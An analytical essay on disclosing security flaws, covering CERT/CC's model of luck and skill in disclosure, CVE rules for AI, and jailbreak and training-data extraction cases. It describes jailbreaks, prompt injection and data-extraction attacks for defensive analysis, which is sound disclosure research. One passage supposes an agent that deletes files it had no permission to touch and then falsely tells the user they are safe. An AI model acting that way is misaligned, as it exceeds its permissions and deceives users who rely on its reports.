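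A vendor that has a patch ready before the public hears of a vulnerability may have handled the case well, or it may simply have been lucky that nobody else found the vulnerability first. Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring proposed a way to tell the difference in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, which CERT/CC lists with its own research on disclosure. They describe the life of a vulnerability as a sequence of six events:

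- the vendor becomes aware of it;
- a fix is ready;
- deployers have installed the fix;
- the public becomes aware;
- an exploit (a program or method that uses the vulnerability) becomes public;
- someone observes attacks.

Six events can be arranged in 720 orders, but most of these are impossible or unrealistic. A vendor must know about a vulnerability before it can fix it, and the fix must exist before anyone can install it. These two constraints leave 120 orders, a sixth of the total.

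Two further rules reduce the number again. If an exploit is published while the public is unaware, public awareness follows as the very next event. If the public knows and the vendor does not, the vendor finds out next. Attacks can come at any point that does not interrupt one of these forced steps. The remaining orders fall into four groups:

- The vendor knows before the public, and the public knows before an exploit appears. Leaving attacks aside, vendor awareness comes first, and the other four events can interleave in 6 ways. Attacks can then go in any of 6 places, which makes 36 orders.
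- The vendor knows before the public, but the public learns through an exploit. The exploit and public awareness now form a single block, which has 3 possible positions relative to the fix and its deployment. Attacks have 5 possible places, which makes 15.
- The public knows before the vendor, and no exploit is out yet. Public awareness and vendor awareness form a block at the start. The exploit has 3 possible positions after it and attacks have 5, which again makes 15.
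- An exploit alerts the public, and the public alerts the vendor. These three events form one block, followed by the fix and its deployment. Only attacks can move, with 4 possible places, which makes 4.

The total is 70, the number that Householder and Spring give.

Some of these orders are better than others. Householder and Spring list 12 preferences about pairs of events. Nine of them are that vendor awareness, the fix and its deployment should each come before public awareness, a public exploit and attacks. The other three are that public awareness should come before both a public exploit and attacks, and that a public exploit should come before attacks. This last order is better because defenders can study a published exploit, whereas an attack with a secret one catches them unprepared.

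To estimate the role of luck, the model assumes that at each point every event that could happen next is equally likely. The first event can be the vendor learning of the vulnerability, the public learning of it, a public exploit or an attack. An attack does not settle whether the vendor or the public learns first. Of the other three events, only the first puts the vendor ahead, because a public exploit immediately informs the public. So the chance that the vendor knows before the public is one in three. By the same reasoning, the chance that the fix is ready before the public knows is one in nine, and the chance that deployers have installed it by then is one in 27. The full set of rounded chances is as follows.

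| Event that should come first | Before the public is aware | Before an exploit is public | Before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | 33% | 67% | 75% |
| Fix ready | 11% | 33% | 38% |
| Fix deployed | 4% | 17% | 19% |
| Public aware | | 50% | 67% |
| Exploit public | | | 50% |

Skill is whatever an organisation achieves beyond these percentages. If *e* is the share of cases in which luck alone would satisfy a preference, and *o* is the share observed, then

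skill = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A score of 1 means every case satisfied the preference, 0 means the results were no better than luck, and a negative score means they were worse. Luck alone would give a vendor a fix before the public knows in 11% of cases, so a vendor that achieves this in 80% of cases scores (0.80 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or about 0.78. A vendor that knows about the vulnerability before attacks begin in 80% of cases scores only 0.2, because luck alone would give 75%.

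In the case of the Slammer worm, Microsoft must have known of the vulnerability in its database software before it wrote the patch, and the public learned of it when Microsoft released the patch. NGSSoftware demonstrated the vulnerability in July 2002, which can count as the moment an exploit became public. The worm attacked in January 2003, when many machines still lacked the patch. The order of events was therefore vendor aware, fix ready, public aware, exploit public, attacks seen, fix deployed.

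That history satisfies nine of the 12 preferences, and the three it fails all concern deployment. Under the model, the problem was that deployers had six months to install the patch and did not, although people blamed NGSSoftware for disclosing the vulnerability. Withholding the demonstration might have delayed the exploit or the attack, but it would not have patched any machines.

A single case in which the fix was ready before the public knew is almost no evidence of skill, because that would happen by luck one time in nine. Five such cases in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that happening by luck is about one in 59,000 if the cases are independent.

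The weak point is the assumption that all possible next events are equally likely. If the 70 histories are equally likely instead, the fix is ready before public awareness in 28 of them, or 40%. A vendor that achieved 40% would then show no skill, yet it scores 0.325 against the 11% baseline. Neither assumption describes real attackers, who choose their targets. A company could look skilful simply because its obscure product attracts no attacks. Every history also includes all six events, although many vulnerabilities may never lead to an attack.

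The scores are more reliable for comparing one organisation's results over time, or two vendors with similar products, because an error in the baseline then affects both sides similarly. They also measure everyone's efforts together, so a high score for early fixes may be due as much to the finders' patience as to the engineers' speed.

### What changed when CERT/CC handled AI cases

CERT/CC illustrates the difficulty of AI cases with its own Vulnerability Note VU#425163. The note concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as images of different road signs. Developers usually train them by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a model little by little to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that an attacker can make any classifier trained this way give a wrong answer by feeding it a specially altered input, known as an adversarial example.

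CERT/CC could publish the warning, but it could not work out whom to coordinate with. The researchers who described gradient descent had not put it into any product, and another academic paper from them would not fix the systems already in use. Developers whose software used such classifiers could have acted, but CERT/CC had no list of them and no easy way to tell whether a given product used one of these classifiers. The case is one reason CERT/CC doubts that vendors are always best placed to fix problems in AI.

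The possible histories fit this case badly for the same reason. The public can learn of a weakness in a training method all at once, but thousands of vendors may learn of it at different times, or never. Each product would need its own history, and many of those histories might never include a fix.

VU#425163, the classifier case, doesn't show that coordinated disclosure fails for AI in general. It is an extreme example because it concerns a whole method of training. A jailbreak of one company's model has an obvious vendor. The bank's consultant could report it to the developer and, after two weeks without an answer, ask CERT/CC for help, as with any other software.

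In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), Spring, Galyardt, Householder and colleagues, all from the institute that houses CERT/CC, set out the questions to answer before existing practice can cover automated reasoning systems. They kept CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability and suggested some answers, but thought the hardest questions might require a new approach to managing vulnerabilities, developing the systems, or both.

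The institute then created a separate team for this work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the institute's researchers saw an urgent need for such a team in the summer of 2023, and Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented its early lessons at a security conference in 2024. Carnegie Mellon University assigned the team to respond to AI security incidents and research how to reduce vulnerabilities in AI systems.

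By July 2026 the emphasis had moved towards using the existing process. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, through which reports of AI flaws enter VINCE and CERT/CC's ordinary procedure. McIlvenny called it a place for AI researchers to learn how such flaws fit into coordinated disclosure. She wanted them to learn from the security field and "change it where it needs to be changed". This aim is more modest than a new paradigm, and probably right for weaknesses with a known vendor. It does not help with a case like VU#425163, where no one was able to make the repair.

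Reporting is the step that changes least for AI systems. A developer needs to know which version of the model was attacked, how, and with what effect, just as it would for a browser. The version can be harder to identify, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers may change it without the finder noticing. The draft advisory, the agreed date and the vendor's right to comment need no adjustment.

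Discovery is more awkward, because CERT/CC wants finders to avoid systems with real users, and a finder studying a model that runs only on the developer's servers has no private copy to attack. In practice, the finder can either send requests to the live service or ask the developer for a separate test environment. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the finder can run it on an isolated computer instead.

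During validation, the vendor must decide whether the report describes a violation of its security policy. Many AI developers have written policies on what their models should refuse but have not specified which failures count as security problems. The vendor must also reproduce the result. A jailbreak that works in one attempt out of ten can look false to an analyst who tries it only twice.

Remediation is the step that changes most for AI systems. CERT/CC warns against fixing only the demonstrated attack, which assumes that engineers can find the underlying cause, such as a missing check in the code. A developer can train a model to refuse the wording in a report, or add a filter that blocks it, and still not know whether a paraphrase will work. This makes the reporter's help in confirming the fix more valuable, provided they try variations as well as the original attack. Retraining a model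 may also take longer than 45 days. CERT/CC already allows more time for changes to the core of an operating system, and could reasonably do the same for retraining.

Fixes for AI models can be far easier to deploy than the fix for Slammer was. A developer that runs its own model can, like any cloud provider, install a fix for every customer at once, which makes the three preferences that were not met in 2003 much easier to satisfy. A model with released weights is more like the small connected devices that worry CERT/CC, whose owners may never install an update. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded.

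## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

Disclosure deadlines and identifiers matter only once somebody accepts that a report describes a vulnerability. Few vendors would dispute that a leaked password is one. A chatbot that explains how to commit fraud violates its developer's rules, but nobody has broken into anything, and the disclosure process may not cover it.

### The CVE definition and the assignment rules

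The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability in two parts. One part describes a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". These are the traditional aims of computer security: keeping information from people who should not see it, preventing unauthorised changes, and keeping a system usable. The other part repeats CERT/CC's definition, which depends on whether someone can violate a security policy. Only a semicolon separates the two, and it is unclear whether a vulnerability must satisfy both. This matters for AI because a jailbreak can violate a developer's policy without exposing or altering any data.

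The organisations that assign identifiers, called numbering authorities, include many vendors. An authority should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, expects the vulnerability to become public, and has responsibility for that kind of product or finding. The lack of a fix is no reason to refuse. Several other rules affect AI cases:

- If the vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability, other authorities should agree.
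- Behaviour without a security impact should not count. Examples of such an impact include giving an attacker more access or making a system less available.
- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or blocking attacks should not count, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.
- A product that someone has modified to make it malicious may count.
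- An authority may not decide on the type of technology alone, and AI is one of the examples given.
- An authority that still cannot decide after an honest effort should assign an identifier.

If the bank's consultant wants an identifier for the jailbreak, they have to start with the numbering authority whose scope fits best. That is usually the vendor, which here would be the model's developer. If the developer denies that a vulnerability exists while the finding is still private, the consultant can only use the programme's dispute procedure. Once the finding is public, the developer has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or doesn't answer, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of numbering authorities) must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, have another authority assign the identifier.

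The same procedure applies when a vendor announces in advance that it will not assign identifiers. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and OpenAI generally assigns no identifier for problems on its own servers. Under the programme's rules, OpenAI's decision on a published jailbreak is not final. But a Root would still have to apply the rule on imperfect detection, and might well reach the same decision.

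The August 2026 revision reworded that rule. It also requires authorities to accept requests without terms that hinder assigning and publishing an identifier, and an authority that doesn't do so loses its right to decide first. The change would help a finder whose only route to a vendor is a bug bounty with a secrecy clause. The previous revision, from May 2025, dealt largely with products that vendors no longer support, and neither revision changed the definition to fit AI.

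Separate guidance on AI has been slow to arrive. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that in January a working group was drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should receive identifiers. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, dates the group to August 2024 and reports an early view that bypassing detection would generally not qualify for an identifier, while exposing personal data could. By October 2025 the board had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection and faults in the code that loads model files. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications built around models, and board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The CVE programme does not appear to have published a final version.

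### VU#425163 and the rules of 2020

The classifier case, VU#425163, tests the definition harder than any jailbreak. CERT/CC published the note on 19 March 2020. In its formal statement, *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is the correct label, and *f*(*θ*, *x*) is the label that a neural network with parameters *θ* gives to *x*. A loss function *L* measures how wrong an answer is. Training aims for the *θ* that minimises the expected loss,

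E[*L*(*f*(*θ*, *x*), *y*)].

Finding that minimum exactly usually takes too much computation, so developers use gradient descent to reach a good approximation, *θ̂*. CERT/CC claims that an attacker can then take an input *x* that the network labels correctly and find an altered input *x′* that differs from *x* by less than a small amount *ε* but gets a quite different label.

The claim cannot be true for every *ε*, because a small enough change leaves an input's label as it was unless the input lies exactly on the border between two labels. It therefore depends on choosing an *ε* that suits the use, such as the size of a change to a road sign that a human driver would ignore.

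CERT/CC estimated that known attacks took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. Its examples were speech recognition that transcribes words chosen by the attacker, face recognition fooled by glasses frames, and a Tesla that changed lanes on a closed course because of stickers on the road. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. Developers can include altered inputs in the training data, which makes attacks considerably harder but does not guarantee protection. CERT/CC's note lists no CVE identifier.

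Spring and colleagues, several of whom had helped write the note, asked whether it should have received one. They applied version 3.0 of the assignment rules, which was then in force.

The 2020 rules for deciding what counts as a vulnerability started with the vendor's opinion, but gradient descent has no vendor. The programme had assigned an identifier to a weakness in MD5, an algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files, but a standards body maintains MD5's specification. Spring and colleagues had more success applying another test, whether an issue violates a security policy. They suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rates could serve as its policy, which an attacker violates by feeding it inputs that would otherwise be rare. The rules also allowed an authority to count a newly reported problem if it had a negative impact, and some products that use gradient descent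 would certainly suffer such an impact.

The number of vulnerabilities depended on whether developers could use the method safely. If they could, the rules required a separate identifier for each product that failed to do so. For example, computer arithmetic with decimal fractions produces well-known rounding errors that programmers know how to handle, so a program that handles them badly is at fault. If there was no safe way to use the method, the rules required one identifier for the method itself. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so they counted one vulnerability.

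The remaining rules were easy to meet. CERT/CC had authority over vulnerabilities it coordinated, the note was already public, no identifier existed yet, and gradient descent was available to everyone. They concluded that VU#425163 seemed to qualify for an identifier by the letter of the rules.

Many CERT/CC analysts disagreed. They worried that the method had no owner, and that some models never receive input an attacker can influence. They also objected that a CVE identifier for gradient descent would require organisations to fix something that nobody knew how to fix. Many organisations must fix every vulnerability that has an identifier within a set time, and US government agencies generally take a "known" vulnerability to mean one in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only entries with CVE identifiers.

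The analysts preferred to treat the problem as a weakness in the sense used by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of mistakes. The CVE list, by contrast, describes particular products that contain them. CWE already had an entry for recognition systems that handle altered inputs badly. Spring and colleagues left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

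The analysts seem to have been right about VU#425163, because the harm depends on the product. The same method that makes a photo album mislabel a cat could make a car leave its lane, and only the second has an obvious security impact. A CWE entry can warn developers about the method, and an identifier for the car's software would show its owners which versions are affected. The lack of a fix would not have been a good reason, since under current rules authorities should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

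### Identifiers for models

Spring and colleagues also considered giving identifiers to individual trained models. A model is much more like a product than a training method is, since it has a version and can stay in use for years. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely available systems for detecting people in images. With an identifier for those models, CERT/CC could have offered specific advice, such as adding infrared cameras, because a thermal pattern is harder to make than a printed one. CVE-2019-8760, which concerned Apple's Face ID, may be a precedent, since Apple fixed it by improving the machine learning models.

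The drawback was that every trained model they knew of was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so each new release would start with an open identifier. Researchers might take this as a mark against their work and stop sharing models.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* would rule out nearly all CVE identifiers for models. NVIDIA compares a model to a database. If an application passes an attacker's commands to its database, the database works as designed and the application is at fault. In the same way, NVIDIA argues, a model that answers a hostile prompt is doing what it was trained to do, and the application should have controlled access or filtered the query. NVIDIA applies this reasoning to jailbreaks, leaked training data and bias. It also doubts that an identifier would be useful if it only recorded that one more model has a weakness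 common to all models. It makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because the altered weights are distinct and users can find and replace them.

NVIDIA develops models and has an interest in keeping them off the list, but its point about usefulness is sound. The claim that a model is working as designed is weaker, because under CERT/CC's definition a design decision can cause a vulnerability. The database comparison is also imperfect. Programmers can reliably separate data from database commands, but a language model receives both data and instructions as text, and developers have no equally reliable way to make it treat some of that text purely as data.

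The current rules for shared components allow for this difference. If a component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. Prompt injection falls in between, because an application can be safe if it denies the model access to anything valuable, but it may then be of little use. For uncertain cases, the rules recommend a separate identifier for each affected product. This is the result NVIDIA prefers, but it does not imply that the model is free of fault.

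CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in the database of Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, describes a type of weakness in which prompts are built so that the model cannot distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. One example is CVE-2024-3303, an identifier for GitLab's platform for software projects, where an attacker could use prompt injection to extract a private issue.

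### Flaws and Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Many AI failures, such as discrimination and false answers, need no attacker, so few of them would fit on the CVE list even if its rules changed. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a parallel process for these failures, based on the wider concept of a flaw. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design.

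Intent and scope come from the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. Cattell and colleagues would require a card for the whole system, including any filters around the model. Its intent section would state what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. Its scope section would list known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year. A reportable flaw is therefore a departure from the stated intent that the scope section doesn't exclude, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one system and not in another. Hate speech from a bare language model may be a documented limitation, but it is a flaw in a product whose developer promises in the card to block it.

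AI models are expected to make some mistakes, so one misfiled email does not show that a spam filter is broken. A reliable way to get past the filter is worth reporting, and so is an error rate higher than promised. Some failures are serious enough to report after a single instance.

One of the paper's sample targets is a malware detector that wrongly flags no more than one harmless file in a thousand. A detector that exactly meets this target would raise, on average, 10 false alarms in 10,000 harmless files. Finding 12 would be little evidence of a flaw, because such a detector would raise at least that many about three times in ten. It would raise 25 or more less than once in ten thousand such tests, so 25 would be good evidence of a flaw. This reasoning requires a fair sample of files. If a finder searches for files that trigger false alarms, the number found isn't evidence of the detector's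 false alarm rate.

A report under this process contains sample inputs, the outputs the system should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The developer checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the intent and falls within the scope. It may also reject a report on statistical grounds. The finder can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which may examine confidential developer data that the finder never sees. Once the developer accepts a flaw, an automatic system reruns the samples periodically, since the problem may return in a later version of the model.

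The obvious weakness is that developers write the card, so if a developer promises very little, very few failures count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues describe the card for one of Mistral's models as too sparse for their process. Their remedy is a clause on common use. When enough people use a general-purpose model for something its developer did not plan, that use becomes part of the card and finders can report failures in it. The panel can also consider harm in a common use before the card changes, and may recommend publication even if the problem remains out of scope.

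This clause would stop a developer from denying responsibility for, say, medical questions that millions of people ask its chatbot. But Cattell and colleagues do not set the threshold ("X% of users or Y number of deployments"), and only the developer knows the usage figures for a model that runs on its own servers. The clause would work much better if the panel could demand those figures.

### The trial at DEF CON

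Cattell acknowledged in the AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the process was untested when its inventors proposed it. They planned to try it at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. Participants would receive a detailed model card and prepare statistically valid reports with testing software from the UK's AI Safety Institute. The vendor would respond, independent experts would settle disputes, and the organisers would publish all the data.

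The target was OLMo, an openly released language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a study of the event, the organisers opened on 9 August by telling a packed session that the hackers there would fail to find flaws in the model. The study warns that flaw reporting could begin with the same hostility between finders and companies as vulnerability reporting once did. It describes the event as a large-scale stress test of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure and reports technical, legal and ethical difficulties.

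The trial helped find practical problems in the process, but it involved a cooperative vendor and an open model. It could not test what happens when a company with a closed model disputes a damaging report, keeps its usage data secret and ignores the panel.

### Six hard examples

The two definitions give different answers for most of the failures that people associate with AI.

| Example | Vulnerability under the CVE rules? | Flaw under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure? |
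|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection makes an agent leak files | Yes, normally in the application | Yes, if the card promises to protect the files |
| A universal jailbreak | Disputed | Yes, if the card promises refusals |
| A model reveals its training data | Possibly, if the data was private | Yes, unless the card excludes it |
| A biased answer | No | Only as part of a pattern that contradicts the card |
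| A false answer | No | Rarely for one answer; yes for an error rate above the stated one |
| An agent deceives its user | Not for the deception alone | Yes, if the card promises honest reporting |

An agent that leaks information to an outsider without permission is the easiest case to classify as a vulnerability. The leak is a loss of confidentiality under any definition, and the GitLab case is a precedent.

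A universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, is the hardest case to classify. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. On this view, the vulnerability is whatever in the model or its filters lets the jailbreak work. A developer that trains its model to withhold help with weapons has set something very like a security policy, and the jailbreak violates it even though the attacker gains no files or accounts.

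Under the rule on imperfect detection, an ordinary jailbreak that occasionally gets through would not qualify for an identifier, because no developer claims that its safeguards stop everything. The case for an identifier is stronger for a universal jailbreak, since a safeguard that fails on nearly every kind of harmful request may be fundamentally ineffective. It is also stronger for a jailbreak that works because of a specific mistake, such as a filter that skips part of the input. The developer can settle the matter by calling the problem a vulnerability, and other numbering authorities should then agree.

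Whether reproducing training data counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what the data contains and whether it was already public. A model that repeats a stranger's medical record has disclosed private information, and the harm to that person is much the same even if the model was performing normal inference. If the text was already on a public website, a breach of confidentiality is much harder to show. In one case that Cattell and colleagues cite, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days. The ordinary disclosure process worked well in that case, and nobody had to decide first whether the finding was a vulnerability.

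Bias and falsehood involve no attacker. Spring and colleagues left fairness out of their analysis because engineers don't usually treat it as a security question. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, biased and false outputs can count as flaws, but usually only in large numbers. For example, if a developer promises in a model card that a picture generator will show professions with the demographic mix of the United States, one picture of a male engineer doesn't break that promise. Reports of bias can themselves be biased, which is one reason Cattell and colleagues want a panel.

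A single incident involving a deceptive agent can fall partly under each of the two systems. Suppose an agent deletes files it had no permission to touch, then tells its user that they are safe. If an attacker can cause the deletion, it is a familiar kind of vulnerability. The false assurance may do more damage, because it stops the user from restoring a backup, but on its own it doesn't expose or alter anything. A developer that uses only the CVE definition could fix the permissions, close the case and never investigate why the agent lied.

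### The risk of a flood

The best argument for a narrow definition is that the people who handle reports are already overloaded. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes figures from Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, who counted 48,171 new CVE entries in 2025 and forecast 70,135 for 2026. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described pressure at every stage from checking reports to fixing the faults. The number of reports may rise further, since the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is meant for AI companies that may find software vulnerabilities faster than existing procedures can absorb them. If every wrong or offensive answer also counted as a vulnerability, the serious reports would be very hard to find.

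The most common harms currently have no proper reporting channel. Cattell and colleagues point out that people who discover them turn to social media, journalists or the courts. These work best for people with money or an audience. The New York Times could afford to sue OpenAI over articles that it said ChatGPT reproduced. A job applicant rejected by a biased model usually cannot, and may not know that other applicants had the same experience.

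The objection that AI flaws would flood the CVE list is a convincing reason not to put them all on it, but Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate list. Their requirement of statistical evidence would also reduce the number of entries, because a thousand complaints about the same tendency could be recorded as one flaw. Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred identifiers for models a year, at a time when the CVE list was growing by about 20,000 entries a year. Their estimate predates the spread of language models and is probably too low now.

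Identifiers are most useful when someone other than the vendor has to act, for example by installing a patch or switching off a feature, so it makes sense to keep the CVE definition narrow. A developer deciding which reports to read does not have that reason to be narrow. The consultant who finds the bank's jailbreak cannot tell from outside whether it comes from a broken filter, which might qualify for an identifier, or from a gap in the model's training, which probably would not. The developer can find out only if it accepts the report before classifying it.

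## How long to keep an AI finding secret and how much to publish

A finder who agrees to an embargo expects the vendor to produce a fix during that time, and expects publication to be reasonably safe once the fix is out. With ordinary software, this happens often enough to justify deadlines of 45 to 90 days. But an AI developer may be unable to fix a reported flaw in its model completely, and some findings remain dangerous after the model has changed.

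### What a developer can change

People use the word "fix" for at least four measures, which differ in how long they take and how much they repair.

| Measure | What the developer changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary code around the model, such as the check that decides which files an agent may open | Leaves the model's own behaviour as it was |
| Filter | A separate program that blocks suspicious requests or answers | Misses some reworded attacks and blocks some harmless requests |
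| Retraining | The model's weights | Can be slow and expensive, and may alter unrelated behaviour |
| Change of system settings | What the model may reach or do, for instance which tools it can use | Users lose a feature |

The usual disclosure deadlines work well for flaws that can be patched. If a prompt injection makes an agent leak files, engineers can correct the agent's permissions, and publishing the flaw is then about as safe as publishing a patched flaw in any other program.

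A filter is also quick, but it may stop only the attack in the report. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post by a team whose case appears below, distinguishes patching an exploit from fixing the vulnerability behind it. It compares a language model to a badly written website that runs visitors' text as database commands. A firewall can block every request containing "drop table", a command that deletes data, but an attacker can get the same result in other ways. There are even more ways to reword a request in ordinary language.

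Retraining comes closer to fixing the cause, but a developer may not be able to afford it. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that some problems affect a whole model, and the provider can then only advise users on how to reduce the risk or accept it. Their example is LAION-5B, a public dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its makers took the dataset offline, but models already trained on it might still produce illegal material, and each provider had to choose between retraining and accepting that risk. Retraining can also create new failures. A model that has learned to refuse questions about poisons may also refuse a nurse who asks about an overdose, and a finder who only repeats the original attack would not notice.

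Changing the system's settings can be the fastest measure. The most extreme change is switching the model off, which few findings would justify. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks.

None of these measures reaches downloaded copies of a model, whose users can also leave out the filter and connect any tools they like. It therefore makes little sense to wait for a complete fix when a jailbreak affects released weights. A short embargo can still help companies that have built products on the model, because it gives them time to add a filter or switch models before attackers read about the weakness. Lent and colleagues recommend making a best effort to warn the model's provider, for example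 through the platform that hosts the files. They add that users can replace most language models fairly easily, although this may not be true in critical sectors such as healthcare.

### How quickly a developer can block a new jailbreak

Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on the grounds that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it. It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper, who has found jailbreaks, and Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

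*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) matches that description. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, guarded each of three language models with a separate model that read every request and decided whether to block it. They then attacked the guarded models with six known jailbreak strategies and let the defenders see one or more successful examples of each.

Another language model used these examples to write 1,000 imitations per strategy, similar in style but with different harmful aims. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the imitations and found that training the guard on them, together with harmless requests, worked best. After a single example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6% on average. For altered versions of the attacks, which the guard had never seen, it fell by 93.6%. Across both kinds of attack,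 the trained guard let through about 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with them.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, although the increase was small for the best one. The test probably understates the increase somewhat because, as the researchers acknowledge, its harmless requests came from the same collection of conversations as those used in training.

How much protection a 93.6% reduction gives depends on how often an attacker can try again. Suppose an altered jailbreak worked half the time before the reduction and works in about 3.2% of attempts after it. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 has a 51% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.968²² ≈ 0.51). The guard would discourage casual users, and repeated attempts might give the attacker away, but a patient attacker who avoids detection would probably succeed.

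Peng and colleagues similarly say that rapid response works best when an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious harm, because the developer then has time to notice and react. It may be inadequate if a single answer can cause great damage. The developer must also discover the first successful attacks, and attackers who know how the defence works may design around it. The altered attacks in the test were fixed in advance, so the results do not show how the guard would cope with someone who adapts to it. The three target models date from 2023 and 2024.

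The study supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on the speed of filtering. It provides little evidence about repairing the model behind the guard, because that model stayed the same throughout, and Google may well be right that such repairs take years. But slow repair is a poor reason to refuse reports. A developer cannot train a guard on attacks it has never seen, and Peng and colleagues name responsible disclosure and bug bounties as ways to learn of new jailbreaks early. A developer could reasonably ask a finder for a few weeks to build and test a filter. It has a much weaker case for secrecy until the model itself is fixed, which may never happen.

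### The extraction of training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise part of the text they are trained on, and an attacker may be able to make them repeat it. In 2023 ChatGPT seemed to resist this better than other models, apparently because its training as a chat assistant had hidden the memorised text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an odd, repetitive kind of request that made ChatGPT stop responding like an assistant and produce text typical of the internet. Some of this text, including a real email address and phone number, was copied from its training data.

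The team had to show that ChatGPT was repeating training data rather than inventing plausible text. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they collected about nine terabytes of public web text and looked for exact matches at least 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). To set that minimum, they had compared independently written news articles, found that these never shared more than 25 tokens in a row apart from quotations, and doubled that figure. They recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200 in fees.

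The disclosure took several months:

- On 11 July 2023, one of the researchers noticed the strange behaviour while working on another paper.
- On 31 July, a first analysis found long passages that also appeared in a public dataset.
- In early August, several other researchers came across the same behaviour independently, but did not realise that the text was training data.
- On 30 August, the team sent OpenAI a draft of its paper.
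- On 28 November, after 90 days, it published.

The researchers also sent drafts to the makers of the openly available models they had studied. They thought it was safe to publish by November, and as far as they knew, the attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other commercial model they had tested. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* described an attempt to repeat the attack, in which ChatGPT refused the request.

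That refusal stopped the exploit, but the memorised text was still in the model. The team warned in its blog post that other attacks might reach it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research, describes two attacks that undo a model's training as an assistant. The attacks recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

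In a newer case, the embargo ended without a complete fix. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes a procedure, found in August 2025, for extracting long stretches of copyrighted books from commercial models. The best attempt recovered 95.8% of one book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books tested yielded 10% or less. On 9 September the researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and gave them 90 days, following the practice of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. The first three acknowledged the report. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, and the researchers published anyway.

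The decision to publish is easy to defend for books because the people most directly harmed, authors and publishers, can use the information to complain or sue. A longer embargo would have kept it from them. Victims of a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon could not act on similar notice.

### Choosing a deadline

A sensible deadline depends on the time needed for a fix and on how likely someone else is to find the weakness. The events of August 2023 suggest that someone else can find it within weeks. If, for illustration, independent discoveries occurred at random, once every 180 days on average, the chance that somebody else had found the weakness after *t* days would be 1 − e^(−*t*/180), or 22% after 45 days and 39% after 90. Nobody seems to know the real rate for jailbreaks. It could be much higher than for ordinary software, because anyone who can type a question can look for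 them.

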